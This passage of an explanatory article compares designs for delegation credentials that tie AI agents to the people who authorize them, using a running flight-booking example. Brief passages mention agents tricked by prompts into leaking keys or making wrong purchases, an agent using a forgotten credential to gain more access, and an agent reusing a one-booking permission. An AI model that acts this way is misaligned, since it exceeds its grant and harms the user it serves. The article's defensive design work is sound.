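# Delegation credentials that tie AI agents to the people who authorize them

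## What must a service know when an AI agent acts for someone?

A delegation credential is a signed record that an AI agent shows to an online service. It names the person or organization the agent acts for (the principal), lists what the agent may do and gives the time when that permission expires. An AI agent here is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching a website, calling another program or paying for something. Researchers and standards bodies are building these credentials from tools that websites already use: OAuth, which lets a user give an outside program access to an account without sharing the password; OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is; and verifiable credentials, a general format for signed statements.

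CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry security coalition, distinguishes agents that run from start to finish with no active user from those that act for a user and carry that user's identity and intent through the work. Delegation credentials matter most for the second group, where there is a user to identify.

Suppose Maria tells an AI travel agent to book one flight from Lisbon to Berlin for at most 400 euros within the next 24 hours, and then goes to work. Some hours later, the airline receives a request to buy a seat for 372 euros on her account.

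The airline has only the request to go on. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) lists three things that an outside party should be able to verify: that the requester is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the action. Verifying one does not establish the others. The airline might be sure that the request comes from Maria's agent without knowing whether she would pay 900 euros for business class.

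Whether the requester is an agent can matter a good deal, even though the airline gets paid either way. South and colleagues give a medical example. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The agent handles only text, but the portal treats it as a physician and opens the whole file to it, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent writes a diagnosis without the video and adds a stock caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified the requester as an agent, it could have requested that a human review the video.

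South and colleagues define three terms that recur in this literature. Authentication confirms an entity's identity. Authorization determines what that entity may do and which resources it may use. Auditability lets all parties inspect the claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. People who ask for auditability usually also want a log they can later use to work out who approved an action and which program performed it.

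### Impersonation and delegation

Maria's quickest option is to type her airline password into the agent. The OAuth standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), describes the problems with sharing passwords with outside programs. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It also gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit, so an agent asked to buy one ticket could also spend Maria's air miles or cancel her summer holiday. To shut out one program, she has to change the password, which shuts out all of them. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

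Despite these problems, people are sharing their credentials again, this time with AI agents. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that the practice has quickly become common with both personal and company credentials. Maria could also paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay under 400 euros. South and colleagues reject this arrangement because the spending limit holds only as long as the model makes no mistake and nobody tricks it.

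Developers often use a static API key instead, a fixed string that a program sends with every call to a service. Anyone who has the key can use it. According to NIST, such keys don't prove identity, give broad access and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A third shortcut needs no new secret. When Maria logs in, the airline's website gives her browser a token so that she doesn't have to log in again on every page, and an agent that operates her browser can reuse it. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) writes that such agents bypass the controls that services have built for programs, and that their clicks are nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

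In each case the agent passes for Maria, which is impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the usual technical definitions of impersonation and delegation. Under these definitions, an agent impersonating Maria is indistinguishable from her within the rights that the token covers. If Maria delegates to the agent instead, it keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that it is acting as her representative. Impersonation can still be limited, since a token could allow one purchase in the next hour and name only Maria.

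*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from sharing a credential with the example of a nightclub that admits each member on a secret code. If you tell a friend your code, your friend can get in, but you cannot revoke that access without changing your own code, and the club cannot tell which of you used it. The report counts a grant as delegation only if the giver can revoke it separately and others can attribute its use to the person or program that received it.

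The difference shows up in the airline's log. Suppose the agent buys the 372-euro seat at 14:05.

| Log field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Maria | Maria |
| Acting party | no separate entry | travel agent program |
| Action | one seat, Lisbon to Berlin, 372 euros | one seat, Lisbon to Berlin, 372 euros |
| Basis | Maria's login | Maria's grant: one flight, at most 400 euros, 24 hours |

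If Maria disputes the charge, no one can tell from the impersonation entry whether she bought the seat herself, the agent made an error, or a thief used her password. South calls this a black hole for accountability. The delegation entry at least narrows the dispute to one program and one grant of authority.

Jones and colleagues define the field that makes such an entry possible. Their tokens identify the user under "sub" (subject), and a delegated token also identifies the acting party under "act" (actor). But the actor in their examples is an administrator or another server, and the field itself does not show whether an actor is an AI. The airline needs a further description of the agent, which South and colleagues propose to put in a separate token.

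A more basic limit is that a delegation credential helps only if the agent presents it, and an agent that has Maria's password can simply log in as her. For consumer services, NIST says impersonation will keep spreading unless the secure method is also the easy one.

### Signatures, tokens and keys

The airline must be able to tell a real grant from a forged one, and it does this with public-key signatures. The signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to give out. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message, and changing "400" to "900" in the message makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows that whoever controls the private key signed the text, but not that the text is true. Anybody can generate a pair of keys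 and sign a statement that Maria approved a purchase, so the airline also needs a reason to trust the issuer, the party whose signature it is checking.

A token is the piece of data that a program presents to a service. Many tokens use a format called JSON Web Token, or JWT, which packs a set of claims into a compact string, usually with a signature. A claim is a piece of information asserted about someone or something. Besides "sub", common claims include "iss" for the issuer, "aud" for the intended recipient (the audience), "iat" for when the token was issued and "exp" for when it expires. Times are given in seconds since the start of 1970, so a 24-hour token issued at 1,790,000,000 would expire at 1,790,086,400. A hotel should reject a token whose audience claim names the airline.

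A thief could copy such a token, and its signature would still be valid. If it is a bearer token, the thief could then use it, because the service accepts it from whoever presents it. A stolen key-bound token is harder to use, because the issuer ties it to a public key and the agent must sign a fresh message with the matching private key for each request. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), as a protection against many kinds of token theft.

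Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent built on a language model can keep a secret, since a clever enough prompt might get it to reveal its private key. This is a good reason to keep the key in a separate component that signs on request, where the model cannot read it. Key binding protects Maria against someone who copies the token, but not against someone who persuades her agent to buy the wrong ticket, because the agent can still legitimately use the key.

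### An ordinary OAuth approval

Hardt's example of OAuth is a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service its own token, so the printing service never receives her password. Maria's case has the same four parties. She is the user, the travel agent program is the client, the airline's authorization server records approvals and issues tokens, and the airline's booking system is the service.

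1. The agent directs Maria's browser to the authorization server with a request for permission to make bookings.
2. Maria logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorization server returns her browser to the agent with an authorization code, a temporary proof of her approval.
4. The agent sends the code to the authorization server, authenticates itself as the client and receives an access token.
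5. The agent presents the access token to the booking system, which checks that it is valid and covers the request, and then books the seat.

The authorization server may also issue a refresh token that the agent can use to get new access tokens after the old ones expire. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the booking system.

This already avoids most of the trouble with passwords, because Maria has given one program a limited permission and can revoke it without affecting the rest. But the booking system may not learn which program is calling, because Hardt doesn't specify what the access token contains. The token may be a signed set of claims or a meaningless string that the service has to look up. The permission is often coarse too, because a standard OAuth scope is a list of short labels. A label such as "bookings" can't specify a price limit,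 though later extensions to OAuth can.

OAuth also provides little information about who Maria is. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* notes that plain OAuth cannot show whether or how a user logged in, and adds an ID token that can. An OpenID Provider, a server that logs people in and vouches for them elsewhere, issues this token with an identifier for the user, an audience and an expiry time. The token may also state when the user logged in and how strong the login was. The standard advises against relying on the weakest kind of login, such as an old browser cookie, for anything of monetary value, which would include a 372-euro seat. OpenID Connect is well established, and the United Nations telecommunications agency now has a technically aligned recommendation, ITU's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025). But an ID token is evidence of a login and does not, on its own, give an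 agent permission to buy anything.

Verifiable credentials work more like paper documents. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, uses the example of a university degree. The university is the issuer, the graduate is the holder, and an employer who checks the degree is the verifier. The current version of the format, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2025), became a W3C recommendation in May 2025.

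Verifiable credentials are attractive for agents because the holder can present one to any verifier that trusts the issuer. South and colleagues add that a holder can disclose only the claims that a transaction requires, and need not always depend on one identity provider. However, they say that developers who use verifiable credentials alone would have to rebuild much of the well-tested software that OpenID Connect already has for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting their audience. They expect combinations of the two to be the most practical.

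### What agents change

OAuth has let programs act for people since well before language models could book flights, which raises the question of whether agents need anything new. NIST calls the problems in its post the same ones that have plagued identity management for decades. South finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent works inside one organization while its user is present, but may fall short when the work crosses organizations or continues after the user has left. Maria's booking has both difficulties, since the airline and the maker of her agent are separate companies and she is in a meeting.

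The photo printer fetches and prints photos, so its user can judge the whole job when she approves it. An agent works out its steps as it goes. South notes that ordinary software acts on a button press or a completed form, while an agent may have to extract its task from a voice message or a long email thread. If the direct flights sell out, Maria's agent might consider a connection through Madrid or a cheap package that includes a hotel, and her instruction does not clearly cover either. NIST warns that agents can try unexpected routes to a goal, and that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

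Her absence is less new. South and colleagues describe continued access while the user is offline as a key requirement behind OAuth. But a calendar program that copies her itinerary overnight makes no choices she would want to hear about, whereas an agent may face an unforeseen decision hours or days after she gave the instruction. The agent could message her every time, but NIST expects people who get too many such requests to start approving them by reflex. It notes that attackers already exploit this habit by flooding a victim with login prompts until the victim approves one.

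Agents can also delegate tasks to other agents. Maria's agent might give the fare search to one specialist program and the payment to another, so the request that reaches the airline would come from software she has never heard of. South argues that the airline must then be able to verify every step back to her, including any that cross from one company to another. Bucci and colleagues add that logging these steps is difficult because some agents exist only for seconds, and many may be gone before the system has recorded what they did.

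## What does a delegation credential say, and who signs it?

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed splitting a delegation credential into three linked tokens, one about the person, one about the agent and one about the permission. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that building this kind of infrastructure should be a priority in governing agents. The proposal is a design with worked examples, and the January paper reports no trial with a real service.

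### Three linked tokens

For Maria's flight, the steps would be:

1. Maria logs in to an OpenID Provider, perhaps the company that runs her email account, and the provider issues an ID token about her.
2. She registers the travel agent program with the provider as her delegate, and the provider issues an agent-ID token. A vendor could do this in the background whenever a user creates a new assistant. Every agent in the scheme therefore has an entry with some provider, though not necessarily the same one.
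3. She issues a delegation token that authorizes the agent to book the flight.
4. The agent shows the airline all three tokens, or a verifiable credential that contains or refers to them.
5. The airline checks the tokens, compares the request with the permission, and accepts or refuses.

In an ordinary OAuth approval, Maria grants permission through the airline's own authorization server, so the airline doesn't have to rely on anyone else to confirm it. With a delegation credential, she gives her approval elsewhere, possibly before the agent has chosen an airline. That suits an agent that compares airlines, but each airline must decide whose signatures to trust.

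The user ID token is the kind that websites already use for everyday logins. The agent-ID token contains a unique identifier and can also document the agent's abilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems. In the telemedicine example, the portal would have learned from this token that the agent handled only text. The delegation token holds the permission, its limits and its expiry time. It can also give an address for logging what the agent does and summarize the agent's goal, so that a service can direct the agent to the right page.

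The delegation token contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, which ties it to them. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, changing one character gives a very different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct another text that gives the same string. The airline hashes the other two tokens it received and compares the results with the hashes in the delegation token. If someone substitutes another agent's token, the hashes won't match, even if that token is genuine and has a valid signature.

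South and colleagues describe what a delegation credential contains but do not specify a complete set of field names, so the names below are illustrative. The times are written in words.

```
USER ID TOKEN, signed by the login provider
{
  "iss": "Login Provider",
  "sub": "user-7301",
  "aud": ["Travel Agent Program", "Airline", "Other Airline"],
  "auth_time": "Monday 08:25",
  "exp": "Tuesday 08:30"
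}

AGENT-ID TOKEN, signed by the login provider
{
  "iss": "Login Provider",
  "sub": "agent-52c9",
  "is_ai_agent": true,
  "vendor": "Travel Agent Company",
  "abilities": ["search flights", "book flights"],
  "limitations": ["handles text only"],
  "public_key": "K-agent",
  "exp": "Tuesday 08:30"
}

DELEGATION TOKEN, signed by Maria
{
  "iss": "user-7301",
  "sub": "agent-52c9",
  "aud": ["Airline", "Other Airline"],
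  "user_token_hash": "9f2c...",
  "agent_token_hash": "41ab...",
  "permission": {
    "action": "book a flight",
    "from": "Lisbon",
    "to": "Berlin",
    "number_of_bookings": 1,
    "maximum_price": "400 EUR"
  },
  "iat": "Monday 08:30",
  "exp": "Tuesday 08:30",
  "revocation_check": "address at the login provider",
  "log": "address for reports of the agent's actions"
}
```

The credential identifies Maria as "user-7301" and her agent as "agent-52c9". The airline can use the "public_key" field to check whether the sender is that agent. Maria didn't name an airline, so the audience fields must list every airline the agent might use. The audience of an ordinary login token is usually only the program she logged in to, so the airline would have to reject it.

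The hashes cause a problem when ID tokens are renewed. Login tokens often expire well within a day, and a renewed token has new timestamps and therefore a new hash. If the provider renews either ID token at noon, Maria's delegation token no longer matches it, and she can't sign another because she is in a meeting. The provider could issue ID tokens that last as long as the grant, as in the example. South and colleagues mention hashes as just one way to refer to the other tokens, so the delegation token could instead cite the identifiers "user-7301" and "agent-52c9", which stay the same when a token is renewed. But then Maria's signature would no longer cover the agent description she approved.

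### What the airline checks

The airline can verify the provider's signatures with the provider's public key, or send the tokens to the provider and ask. A full set of checks looks like this:

| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| The provider's signatures on both ID tokens are valid, and the airline trusts the provider | Somebody forged or altered a token, or the airline has no reason to believe this provider |
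| Both hashes match | Somebody combined tokens that don't belong together, or the provider renewed one |
| Maria's signature on the delegation token is valid | Somebody changed the permission, or someone else wrote it |
| The sender can sign a fresh message with the agent's private key | The sender may have copied the tokens |
| The audience includes this airline | Maria addressed the permission to other services |
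| None of the tokens has expired | The permission or a supporting token has lapsed, which needn't be suspicious |
| Maria has not revoked the permission | She has changed her mind, or somebody has reported a problem |
| "user-7301" matches a customer account | The airline can't tell which customer the agent acts for |
| The request fits the permission | The agent is genuine but is asking for too much |

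A request for a 430-euro seat passes every check except the last. The airline should refuse the request, but it has no reason to block the agent, which may return with a request for a cheaper seat. The airline should be more suspicious if the signature is bad.

South and colleagues take three threats to agent IDs from earlier work by Alan Chan and others. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a well-known company, or attach a genuine ID to a different program. Signature checks deal with the first two. To detect the third, an airline receiving a booking request needs proof that the sender holds the agent's key. Chan and his coauthors propose a signature that covers both the ID and the system's output, but then even a harmless edit to the output invalidates the ID. This matters more for an essay that people share and edit than for a booking request, which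 should arrive unchanged.

The airline also needs to tell the agent why it refused. *Agent Authorization*, part of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google contributed to an industry standards group, defines four error codes. Two are final refusals, for an invalid credential and for a request outside the permission. The other two let the service send the purchase back to the person, either because it cannot evaluate one of the limits or because it doesn't accept mandates (signed statements of what an agent may do) for this kind of action. If a service doesn't recognize a limit, AP2 requires it to treat that limit as failed. If Maria had added "no overnight layover" and the airline's software had no rule for layovers, the airline could not ignore that limit and sell the seat.

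Two airlines could each verify that the agent is asking for one booking without knowing that the other has just sold it a seat. AP2 requires the service to return a signed receipt, and the agent then narrows its remaining permission or stops using it. This works if the agent behaves properly, but a misbehaving agent could present the same permission to the second airline, so enforcing the one-booking limit requires a shared record.

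### Who can sign for Maria?

South and colleagues want Maria to sign the delegation token so that nobody can forge it and she knowingly grants the listed powers. In a technical appendix, however, they have the OpenID Provider issue the token, based on the agent's registered identifier. They don't reconcile the two versions. The choice matters because ordinary users have no general-purpose key to sign with, and the registration step doesn't supply one. In that step the provider records the agent, but the paper doesn't describe it recording a public key for Maria, which the airline needs to check her signature.

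The closest thing many people have is a passkey, a pair of keys created for one website, with the private key on a phone, computer or security key. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, describes a successful login as proof that the user who registered the key was present and consented. That consent is to the login. The device signs data about the login and the hash of a small record containing the website's challenge, which is normally a random value. It doesn't sign whatever text the website sends, as Lundberg explains in *Add "sign" extension*.

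Cappalli (2022) wrote in a W3C discussion that there was no intention of expanding the standard, and that signing arbitrary data could harm its security and privacy. Lundberg's later proposal would create a separate key for signatures instead of reusing the login key. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* offers an early version for the company's security keys but warns against using it in production. In *Passkey Signing*, Delitz (2026) reported in September that no stable browser supported the extension.

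Some Europeans could instead sign with a qualified certificate, which gives an electronic signature special standing in EU law. Such a signature would make it hard for Maria to deny later that she had granted the permission. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system, still under construction, that checks each of an agent's actions against a mandate from the principal. In the planned configuration, the principal would sign with a qualified certificate.

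#### The provider signs

If the OpenID Provider signs the credential, Maria doesn't need a key. She logs in, reads and approves the permission on the provider's page, and the provider signs a record of her approval. An airline that accepts logins from this provider can already check its signature.

The signature is then evidence of what the provider recorded. An intruder or a dishonest employee at the provider could create a permission that Maria never saw, and the airline couldn't tell it from a real one. Services already take a similar risk when they accept logins from the provider, but a false login record doesn't usually include permission to spend up to 400 euros.

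#### The agent's vendor signs

AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign. The company first shows Maria the terms on a "trusted surface", such as an ordinary part of its app that the AI model doesn't control, and signs with its own key after she consents. It must ensure that the agent can neither read this key nor use it without going through the trusted surface.

Having the vendor sign the credential is easy for Maria, who needs no credential beforehand, but every airline must decide whether to trust each vendor. The vendor also has an interest in any dispute over what she approved. If Maria says she approved 400 euros and the credential shows 900, the main evidence against her is the signature of the company whose agent spent the money.

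South and colleagues suggest that AI vendors become OpenID Providers or work with one. They think putting the user's identity in the user-agent string, the text software sends to describe itself to a website, is not enough because the website can't verify it.

#### A provider vouches for Maria's key

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for purchases by agents, uses three signatures. A credential provider, such as the issuer of Maria's card, signs a statement that a particular key on her device belongs to her, which is valid for about a year. Her device then uses that key to sign a second statement, which sets her limits, identifies the agent's public key and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. When the agent has found a flight, it signs the final details with its own key, and that signature is valid for about five minutes.

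If Maria is present to approve the finished purchase, her device signs the exact details instead. The agent only forwards them, and its key gets no authority.

AP2's other model is similar. An issuer vouches for the trusted surface where Maria gives her consent, and she can then authorize many agents without each service having to trust each agent's vendor. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, says AP2 and Verifiable Intent are complementary, with AP2 defining how a user's permission is expressed and passed on and Verifiable Intent turning it into evidence that others can check. Both are now with the alliance for standardization. The alliance says its working group on delegation to agents started with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

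This arrangement looks better than having either company sign alone. Maria's signature covers the limits, and the airline has a reason to believe the key is hers. A dishonest provider could still vouch for a false key, but it would leave a signed statement that Maria could challenge. However, Maria must first obtain such a credential, and the airline must accept whoever issued it.

### A mandate signed with a passkey

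In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes using ordinary passkeys without waiting for browsers to support a new kind of signature. The November design puts the hash of a mandate where the login challenge would normally go. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* describes the same substitution for documents. Maria's device performs a normal passkey signature, but the result also commits her to one exact text, because raising the price limit afterwards would change the hash.

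Ganesan designed the system mainly for agents that write and publish code, but the same steps would work for booking a flight. The agent never holds a private key. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware and creates a different one for each agent and service. A third component, the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections.

Registration with the airline would go like this:

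1. The runtime asks the airline to register the agent, and the airline returns a random value.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this airline. It also produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of how the hardware protects the key, and ties it to the random value.
3. The authenticator shows Maria a plain-language version of the mandate on her computer or phone, and she signs the mandate with her passkey.
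4. The airline verifies the attestation, Maria's signature and the mandate. It stores the agent's public key as a separate credential on her account, so revoking the agent doesn't affect her own login.

The mandate identifies the agent's key and the authenticator, and lists the permitted services and actions. It specifies which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate further, and when the mandate expires. Maria can require a minimum level of key protection, from 0 (keys held in software) to 3 (keys held in hardware that also isolates the agent's code).

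When the agent tries to buy the 372-euro seat, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record of the request. The record includes the airline's identity, a fresh challenge from the airline, the mandate's hash, the action and a counter that rises with every signature. Two flags show whether the action falls within the mandate and whether a person approved this particular action. The runtime takes the website's address from the live connection, so a malicious page can't get a usable signature even if the model mistakes it for the airline's site.

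If Maria requires fresh approval for purchases, her phone shows her this one. When she approves it, her passkey signs the hash of the purchase record, so nobody can reuse the approval for another seat.

The airline makes its checks in a fixed order. It first confirms that the agent's credential exists and hasn't been revoked, that the address is the airline's own, that the challenge is unused and that the signature is valid. It then checks that the counter has gone up. If it hasn't, somebody may have cloned the key, and the airline revokes the credential. Next, it checks the mandate's hash and expiry date, the requested action, the level of key protection and, where necessary, Maria's approval. If every check passes, the airline issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key.

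Ganesan has not built the full system, and the security analysis is informal. Ganesan also doesn't specify which website's passkey Maria should use. A passkey belongs to one website, but the mandate can cover several services. If Maria uses her airline passkey, the airline already has her public key, but if she uses her login provider's passkey, the airline has to get that public key from someone it trusts.

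A normal passkey prompt also doesn't show the terms of a mandate. Maria has to trust the authenticator to display the same text that it hashes, and Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator control of her computer from the threat model. Using login signatures to sign mandates creates another risk. In an ordinary login the website chooses the challenge, so a dishonest website could use the hash of a mandate as the challenge and later claim that Maria had signed the mandate. A safe version would need a clear way to tell mandate signatures from logins, which a separate signing key would provide.

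### The same permission in two formats

Even when designers agree on which facts a credential should contain, they disagree about where to put them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) extends the ordinary ID token to hold them. Maria logs in and approves the delegation, then the authorization server checks that she may grant it and issues a new ID token to the agent.

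The required fields identify the agent's type, its AI model, its provider, the particular running copy and the person or agent that most recently delegated authority to it. Stating the purpose of the delegation is only recommended, and listing its constraints is optional. The airline could receive a token that meets the specification and names the language model but omits the 400-euro limit, which probably matters more to Maria.

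In the W3C format, Maria can be the issuer of the credential and the agent its subject. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose this form. They identify both parties with decentralized identifiers, which people or programs generate from their own public keys without asking a central provider. In simplified form, Maria's credential would be:

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "DelegationCredential"],
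  "issuer": "Maria's identifier",
  "validFrom": "Monday 08:30",
  "validUntil": "Tuesday 08:30",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "the agent's identifier",
    "permission": "book one flight, Lisbon to Berlin, at most 400 EUR"
  },
  "proof": "Maria's signature"
}
```

The main differences are:

| | OIDC-A | W3C form in Ramil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Authorization server | Maria |
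| Where Maria appears | "delegator_sub" | "issuer" |
| Description of the agent | Type, model, provider and running copy are required | The agent's identifier, with other details held separately |
| Limits on the permission | Optional field | A permission and a time window |
| Key for checking the signature | The server's | Maria's, found through her identifier |

Under Ramil and colleagues' rules, an action is authorized only if the person owns the agent and has granted it this permission, the current time falls within the grant period, and nobody has revoked the permission. Their example is a trading agent that may make trades of up to $50,000. They propose using a blockchain program to enforce these conditions, but an airline could make the same checks on its own server.

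Credentials about agents can look alike but serve very different purposes, so it matters who issues them. The sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026) also has an agent as its subject, but an outside assessor issues it, and it records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on a test of agents' abilities. It might help Maria choose an agent, but it doesn't authorize the agent to spend her money. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) makes this distinction explicit. It adds a delegate to the usual roles of issuer, holder and verifier, and records the authority in a separate Delegation Grant.

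Employers accept a degree because they know the university, but the airline has no reason to recognize Maria as the issuer of her own credential. Her decentralized identifier lets it confirm that a certain key signed the permission, but not that the key belongs to the Maria who has an account there. She could link the identifier to her account in advance, or present a second credential from someone the airline trusts. Ramil and colleagues suggest that she log in the usual way and then issue the delegation credential to her agent. This is convenient, but it relies on the login provider again.

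Older software poses a problem for the OpenID approach. Sharif proposes a rival OpenID profile that keeps Maria in the "sub" field and adds "agent_id" and "agent_owner", whereas OIDC-A's separate field for the delegator implies that "sub" identifies the agent. Sharif presents the profile as backward compatible because services must ignore OpenID claims they don't understand. But an older airline system that ignores the new fields would identify only Maria and miss both the agent and any spending limit. AP2's rule that an unknown limit counts as a failure is much safer here, although services will refuse more requests until they update their software.

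### Libraries, logins and dependence on one provider

OpenID's biggest practical advantage is that many companies already run tested software for it. South and colleagues add that a service using verifiable credentials might have to consult a blockchain or another shared ledger for each check. They also note that companies with a single sign-on system may prefer to add credentials to it rather than start again.

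A drawback of OpenID is repeated logins, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email program, where the user has to log in again for every account. Maria may have to log in six times before her agent can compare fares at six airlines that require her approval. The agent could skip the full login by presenting its delegation token directly, but each airline would then be less sure that the token is current and valid.

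OpenID also makes it hard to avoid relying on the provider. If the airline has to check every token with the provider, an outage at the provider stops bookings, and the provider can see which services the agent uses. The airline can check a verifiable credential's signature itself once it has the right public key, although it may still need to go online to check whether the credential has been revoked.

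The dependence grows when agents deal with other agents. Suppose the airline uses an AI agent, registered with a different provider, to handle bookings. To check Maria's agent, the airline's agent must contact her provider, which won't answer an unknown program. The airline's agent therefore identifies itself with its own agent-ID token, and Maria's provider asks the airline's provider to confirm that token. Maria's agent must then check the airline's agent in the same way. Both providers have to cooperate before either agent can verify the other.

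South and colleagues suggest embedding a verifiable credential in the agent-ID token. An airline with ordinary OpenID software could process the token, and one with newer software could also read the credential's details about the agent. They leave the reverse, generating an OpenID-compatible credential from a verifiable credential, for future work. Embedding is easier to adopt, but an airline that reads only the outer token won't see the details in the embedded credential, so Maria's spending limit should not be stored there.

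## How much of this can OAuth already do?

Several proposals for delegation credentials add fields that OAuth already has in some form. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group that maintains the OAuth standards met to discuss agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher had asked the AI model Claude to find drafts about agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and multiple authors were competing to use the abbreviation AIP.

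Anyone can post a draft to the IETF. A draft has no official status by itself, and it expires after six months unless updated. A working group can adopt a draft and develop it further. If the IETF's steering group approves the result, the IETF publishes it as an RFC, a numbered document that no longer changes.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) argues that existing standards and a few unfinished ones can handle agents once somebody explains how to combine them. It says many designers reinvent old mechanisms because they don't know about them, and the results don't work together. The six authors come from companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta.

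Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, told the June meeting that OAuth doesn't have the right foundation for what agents need. He is promoting a separate protocol, AAuth, which then had three deployments and four more on the way. Reece (2026) makes a narrower complaint in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, that engineers designed the existing mechanisms for one trust domain (systems under one administration) and few handovers. Another common complaint is that OAuth relies on a user being present to give consent.

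The positions differ less than they seem to. Hardt also said that people should keep using OAuth where it does what they want. Kasselman distinguished quick fixes to existing OAuth systems from a possible overhaul of the infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade. Fletcher called the draft by Kasselman and colleagues a good start but wanted a more capable way to represent delegation. Bjorn Hjelm objected that people were offering solutions without agreeing on the problem.

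Maria's booking is a fair test of both complaints.

### Maria and her agent in one token

RFC 9068, a later addition to OAuth, standardizes the contents of access tokens in JWT format. Kasselman and colleagues use two of its fields. They put the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", the identifier of the program that asked for the token. After Maria approves the agent on the airline's website, the token might look like this, with simplified identifiers and times in words:

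```
{
  "iss": "Airline's authorization server",
  "sub": "customer-4410",
  "client_id": "travel-agent-program",
  "aud": "Airline's booking system",
  "scope": "bookings",
  "exp": "Monday 15:00"
}
```

With these two fields, the airline could already fill in the account and the acting party in its log.

But "client_id" may be too broad. If the travel company runs thousands of copies of its agent under one identifier, the airline can't tell Maria's copy from the others. In November, the OAuth group discussed this problem with WIMSE, another IETF group, which works on identities for running software. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that OAuth's designers have not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Identification gets harder when an agent starts a subagent to do part of the work.

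Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, a name made up of a trust domain and a path within it. This helps if the travel company gives each copy of its agent its own identifier, but not if it counts the whole product as one agent.

#### Token exchange

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, handles cases in which one program hands work to another. It defines the "act" field, which identifies the acting party, and the "may_act" field, which identifies in advance who may become the actor.

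Suppose the travel company has an app where Maria signs in and a separate booking agent that works in the background. The app holds this token:

```
{
  "iss": "Travel company's authorization server",
  "sub": "traveller-88",
  "may_act": { "sub": "booking-agent" },
  "exp": "Monday 15:00"
}
```

The booking agent gets its own token as follows:

1. The app passes Maria's token to the booking agent.
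2. The agent sends the authorization server Maria's token as the "subject_token" and a token about itself as the "actor_token". It also states which service it wants to call.
3. The server checks both tokens and sees that "may_act" names this agent.
4. The server issues a new token that names both of them.

```
{
  "iss": "Travel company's authorization server",
  "sub": "traveller-88",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" },
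  "aud": "Travel company's fare search",
  "scope": "search",
  "exp": "Monday 14:15"
}
```

"may_act" is optional, and a server can decide by its own rules who may act for Maria. The field also covers only who may act, not what the actor may do, such as book a flight to Berlin or spend 400 euros.

The standard allows more than one step of delegation. If the booking agent hands the payment to another agent, a further exchange can put the payment agent in "act" and nest the booking agent inside it. But Jones and colleagues tell services to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only, so the nested names don't by themselves stop an agent from passing on too much authority.

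The same exchange can also produce impersonation. In one example in the standard, a server asks for a token without sending an actor token, and the token it gets back names only the user. A company can therefore support RFC 8693 and still have logs that show Maria doing everything herself.

The standard dates from January 2020, but according to Darinor's company blog post *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), most builders of agent systems have never heard of it. The post gives no figures, so this is an impression. If it is right, a lot of today's impersonation happens because developers don't use what OAuth already offers.

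McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide the "act" field but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Even with better adoption, two companies could both use the field and still misread each other's tokens.

### Showing the agent on the consent screen

An ordinary OAuth consent screen names the client. If Maria uses an assistant app that hosts many agents, she might see the app's name and never learn which agent will spend her money.

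Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, propose to fix this with two additions to the usual approval:

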